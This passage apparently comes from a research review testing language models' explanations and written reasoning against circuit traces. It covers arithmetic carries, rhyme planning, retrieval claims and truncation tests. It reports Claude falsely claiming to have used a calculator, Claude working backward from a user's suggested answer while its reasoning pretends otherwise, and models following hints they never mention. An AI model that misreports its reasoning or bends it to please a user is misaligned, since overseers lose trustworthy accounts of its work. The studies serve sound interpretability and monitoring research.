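The carry can be hard to distinguish from the tens digit of the answer. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues searched for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by swapping activations between pairs of sums. In some pairs, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, the tens digits are the same but only the first sum carries. If the swapped activations contain the carry, moving them from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a swap that transferred the tens digit of that answer, or the whole answer, would have the same effect.

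The apparent carry in Llama came from pairs of this type. Random pairs are a better test. If the original sum is 17 + 25 = 42 and the activations come from 30 + 47 = 77, removing the carry should give 32, while copying the tens digit should give 72. The method failed completely on random pairs, which suggests that it had been copying the tens digit rather than removing a carry.

With both types of pair combined, the best method at the best layer matched the predictions of a carry in 65% of cases in Llama and 44% in Gemma. The researchers consider the Gemma result no better than chance. The best methods scored at least 84% when used to find the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, so they can find some variables in these models. They may still miss a carry that a model represents in a more complicated form.

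Duplicate parts can also make a carry hard to detect. Quirke and colleagues found that no single part was essential for delivering the carry, because several did the same job. Removing them one at a time had little effect, so the researchers initially missed parts of one network's subtraction circuit that mattered only as a group. If a large language model has similar duplicates, testing its components individually could miss a carry. Dalton's attempts to change carries in Olmo-3-7B were mostly unsuccessful, possibly for the same reason.

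How a model divides numbers into tokens also matters. In the small networks, each digit has its own position, so researchers can look for a signal moving from one column to the next. They can't do this when a whole number is one token, because all its digits share a position.

Some language models handle digits separately, and Kruthoff examined three of them, Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. In Llemma, the activations at one position in the answer formed groups according to whether a carry was due, as in the small networks. Removing two attention heads reduced Llemma's accuracy on four-digit sums from 87% to 30%, but those heads bring together the digits to be added, so this doesn't test the carry specifically. Kruthoff calls the evidence from these models suggestive.

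### The same calculation in digits, words and code

Nearly all of this research uses bare sums, but people often ask a model to do a calculation that is part of a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two cases in Claude, though only for one sum.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same types of calculation as bare sums, word problems and Python code. They identified the neurons that most influenced the answer in each format, then selected those common to all three. Llama 3 8B kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers left these shared neurons intact and replaced the activations of the other late MLP neurons with averages. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect.

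The researchers also collected problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as bare arithmetic. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different one.

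That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, and from layer 19 a probe could read the answer in more than half of cases, so the copying may have transferred a finished answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons can deliver an answer in different formats, but not that the model would have calculated it the same way in each format.

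The neurons' roles were also only partly stable. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Most of the others kept some of their types and changed the rest. A mechanism found on bare sums is a reasonable first guess for the same calculation in words, but it needs checking in that setting before anyone compares it with a model's explanation.

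### How far the mechanisms agree

The proposed mechanisms may partly be different descriptions of the same thing. For example, a neuron that is active when the sum is near 180 degrees on the circle with a period of 10 would respond to sums ending in 5, so it would also count as a remainder heuristic and could belong to the units group. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J with helices. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units group of Llama 3 8B, and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristics may be fragments of the circuits for each digit, although they base this on a few neurons that they inspected by eye.

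The studies also disagree. Nikankin and colleagues describe independent rules that add their support together in no particular order, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a procedure with successive steps. It is also unclear whether models calculate the tens digit separately or get it from an estimate of the whole sum. The trace of Claude suggests an estimate, while the swaps in Llama suggest separate digits. Both could be right, since the trace used two-digit numbers and the swaps used three-digit numbers.

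The accounts agree that models can work out the last digit largely independently of the rest of the answer. "I added the ones" is therefore a roughly accurate description of what several models do, but there is no good evidence so far that any language model carries the 1. There is evidence that Claude uses an estimate that makes carrying unnecessary. In open models that treat numbers as single tokens, researchers have mostly just failed to find a carry, and their methods could have missed one. Models that handle digits separately are the most likely to carry, but it is not yet known whether they do.

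The schoolbook description fits the small arithmetic networks best, though not perfectly. Kruthoff's networks process the columns in parallel, and those of Quirke and colleagues resolve the carries from left to right. Both have vocabularies of only digits and arithmetic signs, so neither can produce the schoolbook description.

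## Circuit traces of reasoning written before an answer

Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59 only after giving the answer. When a model writes its steps first, each number in those steps is the output of a forward pass, so researchers can trace it as they would an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the text matched the computation behind it in only one of the three.

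### A square root and a cosine

One problem required Claude to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that Claude reached the result by computing the square root of 64, which is 8. Since 0.64 is 64/100, its square root is 8/10. Lindsey and colleagues call Claude's written reasoning faithful, meaning that it reflects how Claude reached the result.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23423, which Claude can't compute in a forward pass, at least not directly. In one of them, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator. That claim is false even without evidence from a trace, because Claude had no calculator. The trace helps check whether Claude worked out the cosine in some other way and misdescribed how. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that Claude was probably guessing, which they label "bullshitting".

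The model may not have guessed completely at random. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. Its absolute value is above 0.9 about 29% of the time and below 0.1 only about 6%. A model that had learned this pattern could favour some digits over others, and the graph might not show it.

In the last case, the user asked for the same cosine but claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, so an answer of 4 would require a cosine of

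4 / 5 = 0.8

Claude's reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, combined with features for 5 and for dividing by 5. These activated a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which raised the probability of writing an 8. The 5 came partly from the prompt and partly from the words "Multiplying this by 5" in Claude's reply. Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a cosine that fitted, although its written reasoning goes from the cosine to the final answer.

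Anthropic describes the suggested answer as incorrect. If the angle is in radians, its cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78. Claude's value of 0.8 is close enough to the cosine to look plausible to someone skimming the steps. The square root of 0.64 is also 0.8, so Claude reached similar-looking intermediate values by a real calculation in one case and by working backwards in the other.

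### Testing the backward step

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph for the hinted cosine by suppressing each group of features in the original model. Suppressing any group weakened the features that depended on it. Claude became less likely to write a value beginning with 8 when they suppressed the "4 / 5 → 0.8" features or the features that promote the digit 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the reply away from 0.8. The user's 4 and the later multiplication by 5 both helped determine the number in Claude's reasoning, although neither has anything to do with the real cosine of 23423.

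The researchers also varied the answer that the user suggested in both the cosine and square-root problems. On the cosine problem, Claude consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the suggested answer. On the square-root problem, it always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

Varying the hint requires no access to the network's internals, but on its own it shows only that the hint determines the final answer. Claude could have made up any value for the cosine and then multiplied incorrectly to get 4. The suppression results make this unlikely, because they show that the hint affected the intermediate value. A more specific test would replace the features for 4 with features for 3 and check whether Claude writes 0.6, much as replacing the features for Texas with those for California made it answer "Sacramento".

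The graph explains only one token, so it shows a mismatch in only one step of the reasoning. Once 0.8 is in the text, the model can read it in later forward passes and multiply it by 5, so it may carry out that step as written.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find, whereas someone auditing a long piece of reasoning would often not know which step to suspect or what mechanism to look for. The researchers also can't rule out computation that their method misses. This matters most for the calculator case, where they report the absence of a computation. In the hinted case, they found a mechanism that accounts for the 0.8. Even if Claude also tried to compute the cosine undetected, that would not explain why its reasoning followed the hint.

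The graph also doesn't show why Claude paid attention to the hint, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for using hints or for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) might be involved, but they found none in the graph.

Anthropic has since experimented with attribution graphs, among other interpretability methods, as practical tools in its alignment assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to that model's February 2026 system card.

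### Looking for a general signature

Tracing written reasoning one token at a time is too slow for routine use. Lindsey and colleagues therefore proposed looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across many prompts, so that a classifier could detect them automatically. Training the classifier requires many examples known to be faithful or unfaithful. Nobody has traced enough examples by hand, so researchers have relied on substitutes.

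Some studies compare a model's activations with and without step-by-step reasoning. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) gave school maths problems to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. One version of each prompt included three worked examples and the other contained only the problem. When the researchers copied features from the run with examples into the run without them, the larger model gave the correct answer a higher probability. The smaller model did not reliably benefit. In the preprint, they called this a "clear scale threshold", which is a strong conclusion to draw from two models. In the published version, they describe only a contrast between the two sizes.

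Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test their conclusion that step-by-step prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps, so they couldn't compare a written step with a mechanism. The worked examples could have helped in other ways, such as by showing the model what kind of answer to give. The results also don't suggest that a small set of features accounts for the effect, since randomly chosen features often raised the probability more than the features that differed most between the two runs.

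*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) makes a similar comparison in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. When reasoning was switched on, fewer features activated, but they activated more strongly. Suppressing the most active ones disrupted the layout of the answer as well as the reasoning, and the model wrote longer but less informative text. These features may therefore have as much to do with the format of written reasoning as with its content.

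### Wrong steps and unfaithful steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built an attribution graph for each reasoning step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote. They summarised each graph in statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

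On artificial arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one 92% of the time. The best method that didn't use graphs reached 76%, and guessing would give 50%. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. Catching 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K would mean also flagging about 80% of the correct ones.

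The signs of error were largely specific to the task. A classifier trained on the artificial arithmetic scored only 57% on GSM8K. Training on all the tasks together raised this to 71%, so one classifier can learn several patterns, but the researchers found no pattern common to all errors.

An incorrect reasoning step can still be faithful to the model's computation. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set it to zero, Llama wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. The original step was a mistake, but the text accurately described it as a multiplication. By contrast, Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 contained correct arithmetic but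 probably didn't describe how it got the answer. Even a perfect error detector would therefore not show which text was faithful.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect unfaithful reasoning, again in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To reduce the computation needed for tracing, they selected a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what came next. They condensed the traces into one set of numbers per sentence and compared these with the model's average activations over the same sentence. They also included the relationships between sentences in the comparison. The larger the difference, the more likely their method was to classify the reasoning as unfaithful.

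The new method was right in 69 to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. A language model that judged the reasoning from its text was right in 53 to 74%. Zhao and colleagues' classifier, retrained for this task, scored 68% on one dataset and 63% on another, and ran out of memory on the other two. The new method sometimes transferred well between logic, factual and biology questions, but it usually kept less than half of its normal score when either the training or test data consisted of algebra problems.

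These accuracy figures measure agreement with human annotators, who judged the reasoning by observable signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance, rather than by an established mechanism. If the annotators labeled a convincing but false step faithful, the method would learn to accept similar steps. A high score doesn't identify which statement in the text is false. The method compares two things that both come from the model's internal computation, and training pushes them apart whenever the annotators considered the reasoning unfaithful.

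### Detecting the influence of a hint

Researchers can get labels that don't depend on human judgement by asking each question with and without a hint. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) used this method on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already attributed to the model or a tag marking the correct choice. Mirtaheri and Belkin called a reply motivated if the model switched to the suggested option, and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. They kept only replies whose reasoning did not explicitly mention the hint, and trained probes to tell the two apart.

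Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full text, though the advantage was smaller for Llama. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano. Other early probes, trained to distinguish motivated replies from all others, including those in which the model ignored the hint, ranked a motivated reply above one that wasn't 65 to 82% of the time.

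So the activations contain information about whether a hint will change the answer, sometimes before the model has written any reasoning. It is less clear whether the probes detect rationalisation. They could be detecting how uncertain the model is, or whether the hint agrees with the option the model already favours, and either would help predict a switch. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on and whether those features affect the reasoning.

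Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the suggested option at different points in the reasoning. On questions that included an expert's opinion, probe accuracy at one layer of Qwen was 99% at the start, fell in the middle to near chance (25%), and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

The hint may still affect the middle of the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) placed progressively longer portions of reasoning influenced by a hint after the same question with the hint removed.

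The model reached the suggested answer more often when more of the reasoning was included. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change. The word "Wait" often introduces a change of mind, and models given a hint also wrote it 30% less often.

Once a hint has affected a few sentences of reasoning, those sentences push later ones in the same direction, even if the hint is no longer in the prompt. This might explain how a hint can keep influencing the reasoning when a probe can't detect it in the activations. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the cosine problem was unusually easy to trace, because the hint acted on a single number. When a hint has small effects across dozens of sentences, changing which facts a model recalls and whether it reconsiders, an attribution graph for any one token would capture only a small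 part of the hint's influence.

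## General claims models make about how language models work, checked against circuits

Language models also make claims about how they work in general. Many repeat popular theories that a model only predicts the next word, doesn't plan ahead, matches patterns or retrieves stored text. People have written the same things for years, and models learn from what people write. For example, *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024) states that models have "no ability to 'plan' their response". Circuit traces can test some of these theories, whether a person or a model puts them forward.

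### Documented examples

Examples from named models are scattered, and most come from transcripts published for other reasons. In ShortCutsTV's *A Conversation with Claude* (2026), a user asked Claude (version not given) why ChatGPT might think it was a goblin. Claude replied that any large language model asked such a question tends to "pattern-match on its own perceived characteristics", and that models can seem chaotic in how they "retrieve and recombine information".

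In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, ending with revision, and said that it had "read the poem aloud several times". We can reject that claim without tracing the model's circuits, because the model had no means of reading aloud and did not write drafts before replying. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that another step, choosing a simple rhyme scheme, could loosely correspond to the rhyme in the first two lines, which influenced the lines that followed. They still consider the whole description an imitation of how human writers talk about their work.

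Researchers asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. It usually denied having one and contrasted itself with "traditional language models". The denial was false, since the researchers were setting the temperature themselves.

Claude told the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins that humans experience time as a moving point, whereas it processes information more like a map containing all points at once, according to Mindplex's *Richard Dawkins reflects on AI consciousness*. This is partly right about how Claude reads, because each forward pass has all the preceding text available, but it is misleading about how Claude writes, because Claude produces its reply in order and later tokens don't exist when it produces earlier ones.

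No known study counts how often models give any of these descriptions. The closest, DenialBench, covers 4,595 conversations with 115 models (DeTure, 2026, *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*). Each model first chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment" and later described and rated the quality of its thinking. Models denied having preferences at the first step in 11.4% of conversations and made a denial at the later step in 18.0%. At both steps, the rates were between 82 and 95% for Qwen 3.5 models and close to zero for Meta's Llama models.

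These denials concern preferences and experience rather than computation. But if claims about computation vary as much between developers, examples from Claude and Gemini can't show what is typical. Most research on self-description covers other topics. The taxonomy in *Position* (2026) gives examples about internal mechanisms, but they concern what one feature responds to or why one intervention changed an output, and the taxonomy includes no general theories of language models.

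### "I choose one word at a time without planning"

The claim that a model writes one token at a time is true of its output, since each forward pass adds one token. The claim that it doesn't plan ahead is about the computation inside those passes. When writing a rhyming couplet, a model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose a rhyming word early and write a line that leads up to it. Anthropic researchers guessed that Claude wrote without much forethought, as the self-description says.

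Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the computation back from "rabbit". The token "it" at the end of the first line activated features for rhyming sounds. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, those features activated others for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end.

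The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature found in a different poem. They tried the same change at different tokens, one at a time, and it affected the last word only at the line break, where the candidate features had been active.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the word "like", in the middle of the line, to check whether the early candidates affected more than the last word, as a plan should. The "rabbit" features had promoted features for making a comparison, which led to "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different middle that suited "habit". When they let it rewrite the whole line, it changed the line's structure to fit the new ending.

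Researchers then activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, Claude originally wrote about "the peaceful night". With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". In another published example, the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

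The 70% figure measures how well Claude can write towards a word that someone else has put in place, not how often it picks one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the imitation network may have lacked features for the planned words, or Claude may not have planned any. The planned words they did find are enough to make "I never plan ahead" false of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

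### Planning in other models

The same sentence may be more accurate for other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if it represents a later word and that representation both causes the model to produce the word (forward planning) and shapes the text in between so that the word fits (backward planning). A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" before writing "is", but it would probably have written "is" anyway, so that wouldn't be backward planning.

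A model can't reliably choose "an" over "a" unless it has some information about the next word, so the choice is a simple test of whether it has that information. Anthropic gives the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call a person who studies the stars. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences of this kind. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

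Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had active features for "accountant" before it wrote "an". Removing such features made correct uses of "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold corrected many errors, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Hardly anything changed when the right answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, the interventions had much less effect. This suggests that the planned word influences the choice of article through intermediate features rather than directly.

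The same models planned much less when writing couplets. Features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line, and replacing them changed the second line's rhyme in the larger models. The 14-billion-parameter model then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, compared with its normal success rate of 60%. But the middle of the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and altered lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. It was about equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line. In the circuits they traced, the model wrote most of the line with little planning and used the first line's rhyme near the end. They found some signs of local planning, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

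Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the rhyme intervention on four even smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The intervention worked almost exclusively at the last token before the rhyme and never at the line break. Only two of the seven combinations of model and imitation network produced changes large enough to affect the text. When Jacopin activated a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, that word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

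Jacopin looked for features that directly promote a word, which could miss a plan stored in some other form. A further test avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These models don't seem to keep the rhyme at the line break, though a model could still get it from the end of an earlier line, as Qwen-3 does. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises rather than a refutation.

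Model size may explain part of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes can predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break, and that this predictability emerges in larger models of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The probes show only that the activations contain this information, not that the model uses it. Together with the interventions, though, the result suggests that "I don't plan my rhymes" could be false for one model and nearly true for a smaller one from the same developer.

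### "I only retrieve stored text"

The swap described earlier is good evidence that Claude hadn't simply memorised the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing its Texas features with California features changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and Claude wouldn't need to represent Texas to recall a memorised sentence.

The suppression tests had similarly specific effects. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals. When the features for saying a capital were suppressed, it answered with something that wasn't a capital. Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in places other than California, and had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state, perhaps because those features fitted less naturally into the circuit. Hanna and Ameisen report that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, has similar-looking circuits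 for such questions.

Claude does retrieve stored information. It must have learned that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and the graph's more direct route from Dallas to Austin may reflect an association learned from texts that mention the two cities together. The claim "I only retrieve" is wrong because Claude also combines the two facts.

A translation experiment is evidence against a narrower version of the claim, that Claude retrieves particular wordings. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the researchers had to set the new features to about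 six times their usual strength. Separate stores of sentences for each language would not explain why features taken from an English prompt work in all three.

There is a serious argument that language models use a broader kind of retrieval. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) cites Kambhampati's description of them as "n-gram models on steroids" that perform "universal approximate retrieval". An n-gram model predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. The main evidence is that performance on planning puzzles, such as moving coloured blocks into a given stack, falls sharply when researchers give the objects and actions unfamiliar names but keep the logic the same. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this result to argue that a model is "just moving strictly forward" and predicting what a logical explanation usually looks like.

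These tests began with GPT-3 in 2022, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, so the results may not hold for current models. Even where they do, a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the mechanism, because a model could reason through the steps but fail to connect the unfamiliar names to what they stand for.

"I match patterns" is harder to test because the phrase can cover almost anything. Features detect patterns, so the Dallas circuit and the addition pathways both match patterns in some sense. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a more specific version, in which a model infers that a glass may break merely because "glass" and "break" often occur together. The Texas swap shows that Claude can do more than this. The paper also notes that people reason much better about some content than other content, so uneven performance alone doesn't distinguish pattern matching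 from human reasoning.

### "I just predict the next token"

Two things in this description are true. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text, and each forward pass ends in a list of probabilities for the next token. Neither fact explains how the network computes those probabilities.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. The essay's best example is an Anthropic study of how Claude decides where to break a line of text. The line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction, but nobody could have worked out Claude's method from the training objective. Claude represents the number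 of characters in the line as a position on a curve in six dimensions, then compares this with the expected line length using an operation that resembles a rotation.

The next-token objective doesn't limit a model to shallow methods either. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of a geometry text with a missing token that refers to a point, where even the rest of the paragraph doesn't make clear which point. It argues that a system that consistently predicts such tokens correctly must have some sort of understanding. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token error can make a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, produce text that is statistically indistinguishable from the training text over the next *k* tokens, not only the next one. The proof covers only the network's output, so it doesn't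 show whether the network plans.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They first ask why a description of what a model "really" does should stop at predicting tokens, when everything it does is also arithmetic on lists of numbers. Their answer is that developers optimise the model to predict tokens, which gives it a function beyond arithmetic. They then argue that functions can change. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until its manufacturer started redesigning it as a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and seem not to have changed the formula, so its function seems to have stayed the same. They compare language models to Play-Doh because post-training optimises the models to answer questions and give advice.

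The second argument is that describing models as next-token predictors can't explain why their abilities differ. One model might be good at baseball history but bad at explaining how to whisk an egg, while another is good at baking advice, yet both predict the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this description with the view in biology that selection acts only on genes. Genes are copied from one generation to the next, but biologists also need to study how they work together in genomes and organisms. Similarly, next-token prediction explains how a model assembles a paragraph, but leaves out what the model has learned about how words, sentences and answers fit together.

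The first argument is weaker here than the second. It shows that an assistant has a purpose beyond prediction, but a model could have the purpose of giving advice and still choose every word without planning. It also doesn't apply to a model without post-training. The second argument depends on what is inside the network. In 2024, Grzankowski and colleagues relied mainly on the fact that attention draws on many earlier tokens, which a defender of "just next-token prediction" could easily accept. The rhyme and Dallas experiments support this argument better because they identify particular internal steps and show that changing those steps changes the text.

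The best case for the deflationary description accepts these findings. Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, calls it "an engineering fact" that language models predict the next token, and finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. On this view, the "rabbit" features are part of how Claude predicts tokens, and calling them a plan adds nothing to the engineering account. The description also discourages people from assuming that a model which "plans" has intentions like theirs, and it helps explain why models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model generates plausible text from learned associations without an outside check on whether the text is true.

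"I predict the next token" is a correct description of a model's output. It becomes misleading when a model uses it to support another claim, as in "I only predict the next token, so I can't plan". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly points out that systems that use tools can carry out a series of actions by predicting tokens, because the tokens can be commands whose results become input to later predictions.

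The training objective does affect how much a model plans, though. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during the first stage of training, the network receives the correct earlier tokens regardless of its own predictions. If it wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model can predict the next word from there. One bad choice therefore adds little to its loss, so training only weakly encourages it to learn to plan. They suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage planning more strongly, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

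## Experiments that remove or alter written reasoning steps

A model adding 36 and 59 step by step might write that 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, and answer 95. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on these steps by changing them. If they delete the carried 1, a model that works from its text should answer 85, which would be good evidence that it used the written 1 as a carry. If the model still answers 95, it either ignored the change or recovered the carry from somewhere else, such as the question. A different wrong answer, such as 73, would show only that the change disturbed the model. Most of these experiments don't require a circuit trace, so researchers can run them on hundreds of problems.

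### Four ways to test a written step

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced the two most common tests. In truncation, researchers cut the reasoning off after a step and make the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer as it did after the full reasoning, it didn't need the remaining steps to reach that answer. In corruption, researchers insert a mistake into a step and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, but some later studies leave the rest of the text unchanged.

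In attention suppression, researchers leave the text intact but prevent later token positions from attending to a chosen step, so later forward passes can't take information from it directly. This introduces no obvious mistake for the model to correct, but the model may still get the same information from a neighbouring step.

The fourth test is to swap reasoning between models. Researchers give one model the steps that another wrote for the same problem and compare the answers. Incorrect reasoning is especially useful because if a model can solve a problem unaided but repeats another model's wrong answer after reading that model's reasoning, the text must have influenced its answer.

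None of these tests can detect a cause that the model never wrote down. To study such omissions, researchers add a hint to the question. Turpin and colleagues (2023) made (A) the correct option in every example question, which lowered the models' accuracy on new questions, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified the wrong answer (*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, 2024). Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet several kinds of hint, and it mentioned the ones it had used only 25% of the time on average. When they trained it in settings that rewarded following hints to wrong answers, it learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of these settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic points out that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that leaving out its real reasons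 might be harder for a model on more difficult tasks. Even when a model doesn't mention a hint, its written steps may still have affected the answer, because a hint can act through them. In the cosine problem, for example, the suggested answer determined a number in Claude's reasoning.

### When the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used truncation to find out when a model's answer settles. They tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After every sentence of reasoning, they cut the text, added words that forced a final answer, and recorded the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the most likely next token. The contribution of a sentence is then

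change in confidence = confidence after the sentence − confidence before it

They call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, this increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged in one jump rather than gradually. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The models often questioned or rechecked the answer afterward, but this had little effect on their confidence in it.

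The researchers then corrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems by changing some of the numbers by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 95% of runs. When they removed the later text and changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, it kept its answer in 61%. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 72% and 27%.

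The text after the boundary therefore matters less, but corrupting half of the numbers in it still changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs. The model may no longer need correct steps at that stage, even though incorrect ones can still lead to a wrong answer.

The result also doesn't show that rechecking is useless. Scalena and colleagues identified the boundary after the reasoning was complete, as the largest jump in confidence. A late check that found a mistake and changed the answer would probably have produced the largest jump and become the boundary itself. Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave one answer with fairly high confidence and later replaced it. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b wrote more than twice as much when this happened as when it went directly to its final answer.

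Scalena and colleagues excluded reasoning for problems that the model could already answer correctly without it. They kept the rest only if the full reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence. Their figures therefore describe cases in which reasoning helped. Even in these cases, much of the reasoning came after the answer had settled.

### Whether the content of a step reaches the answer

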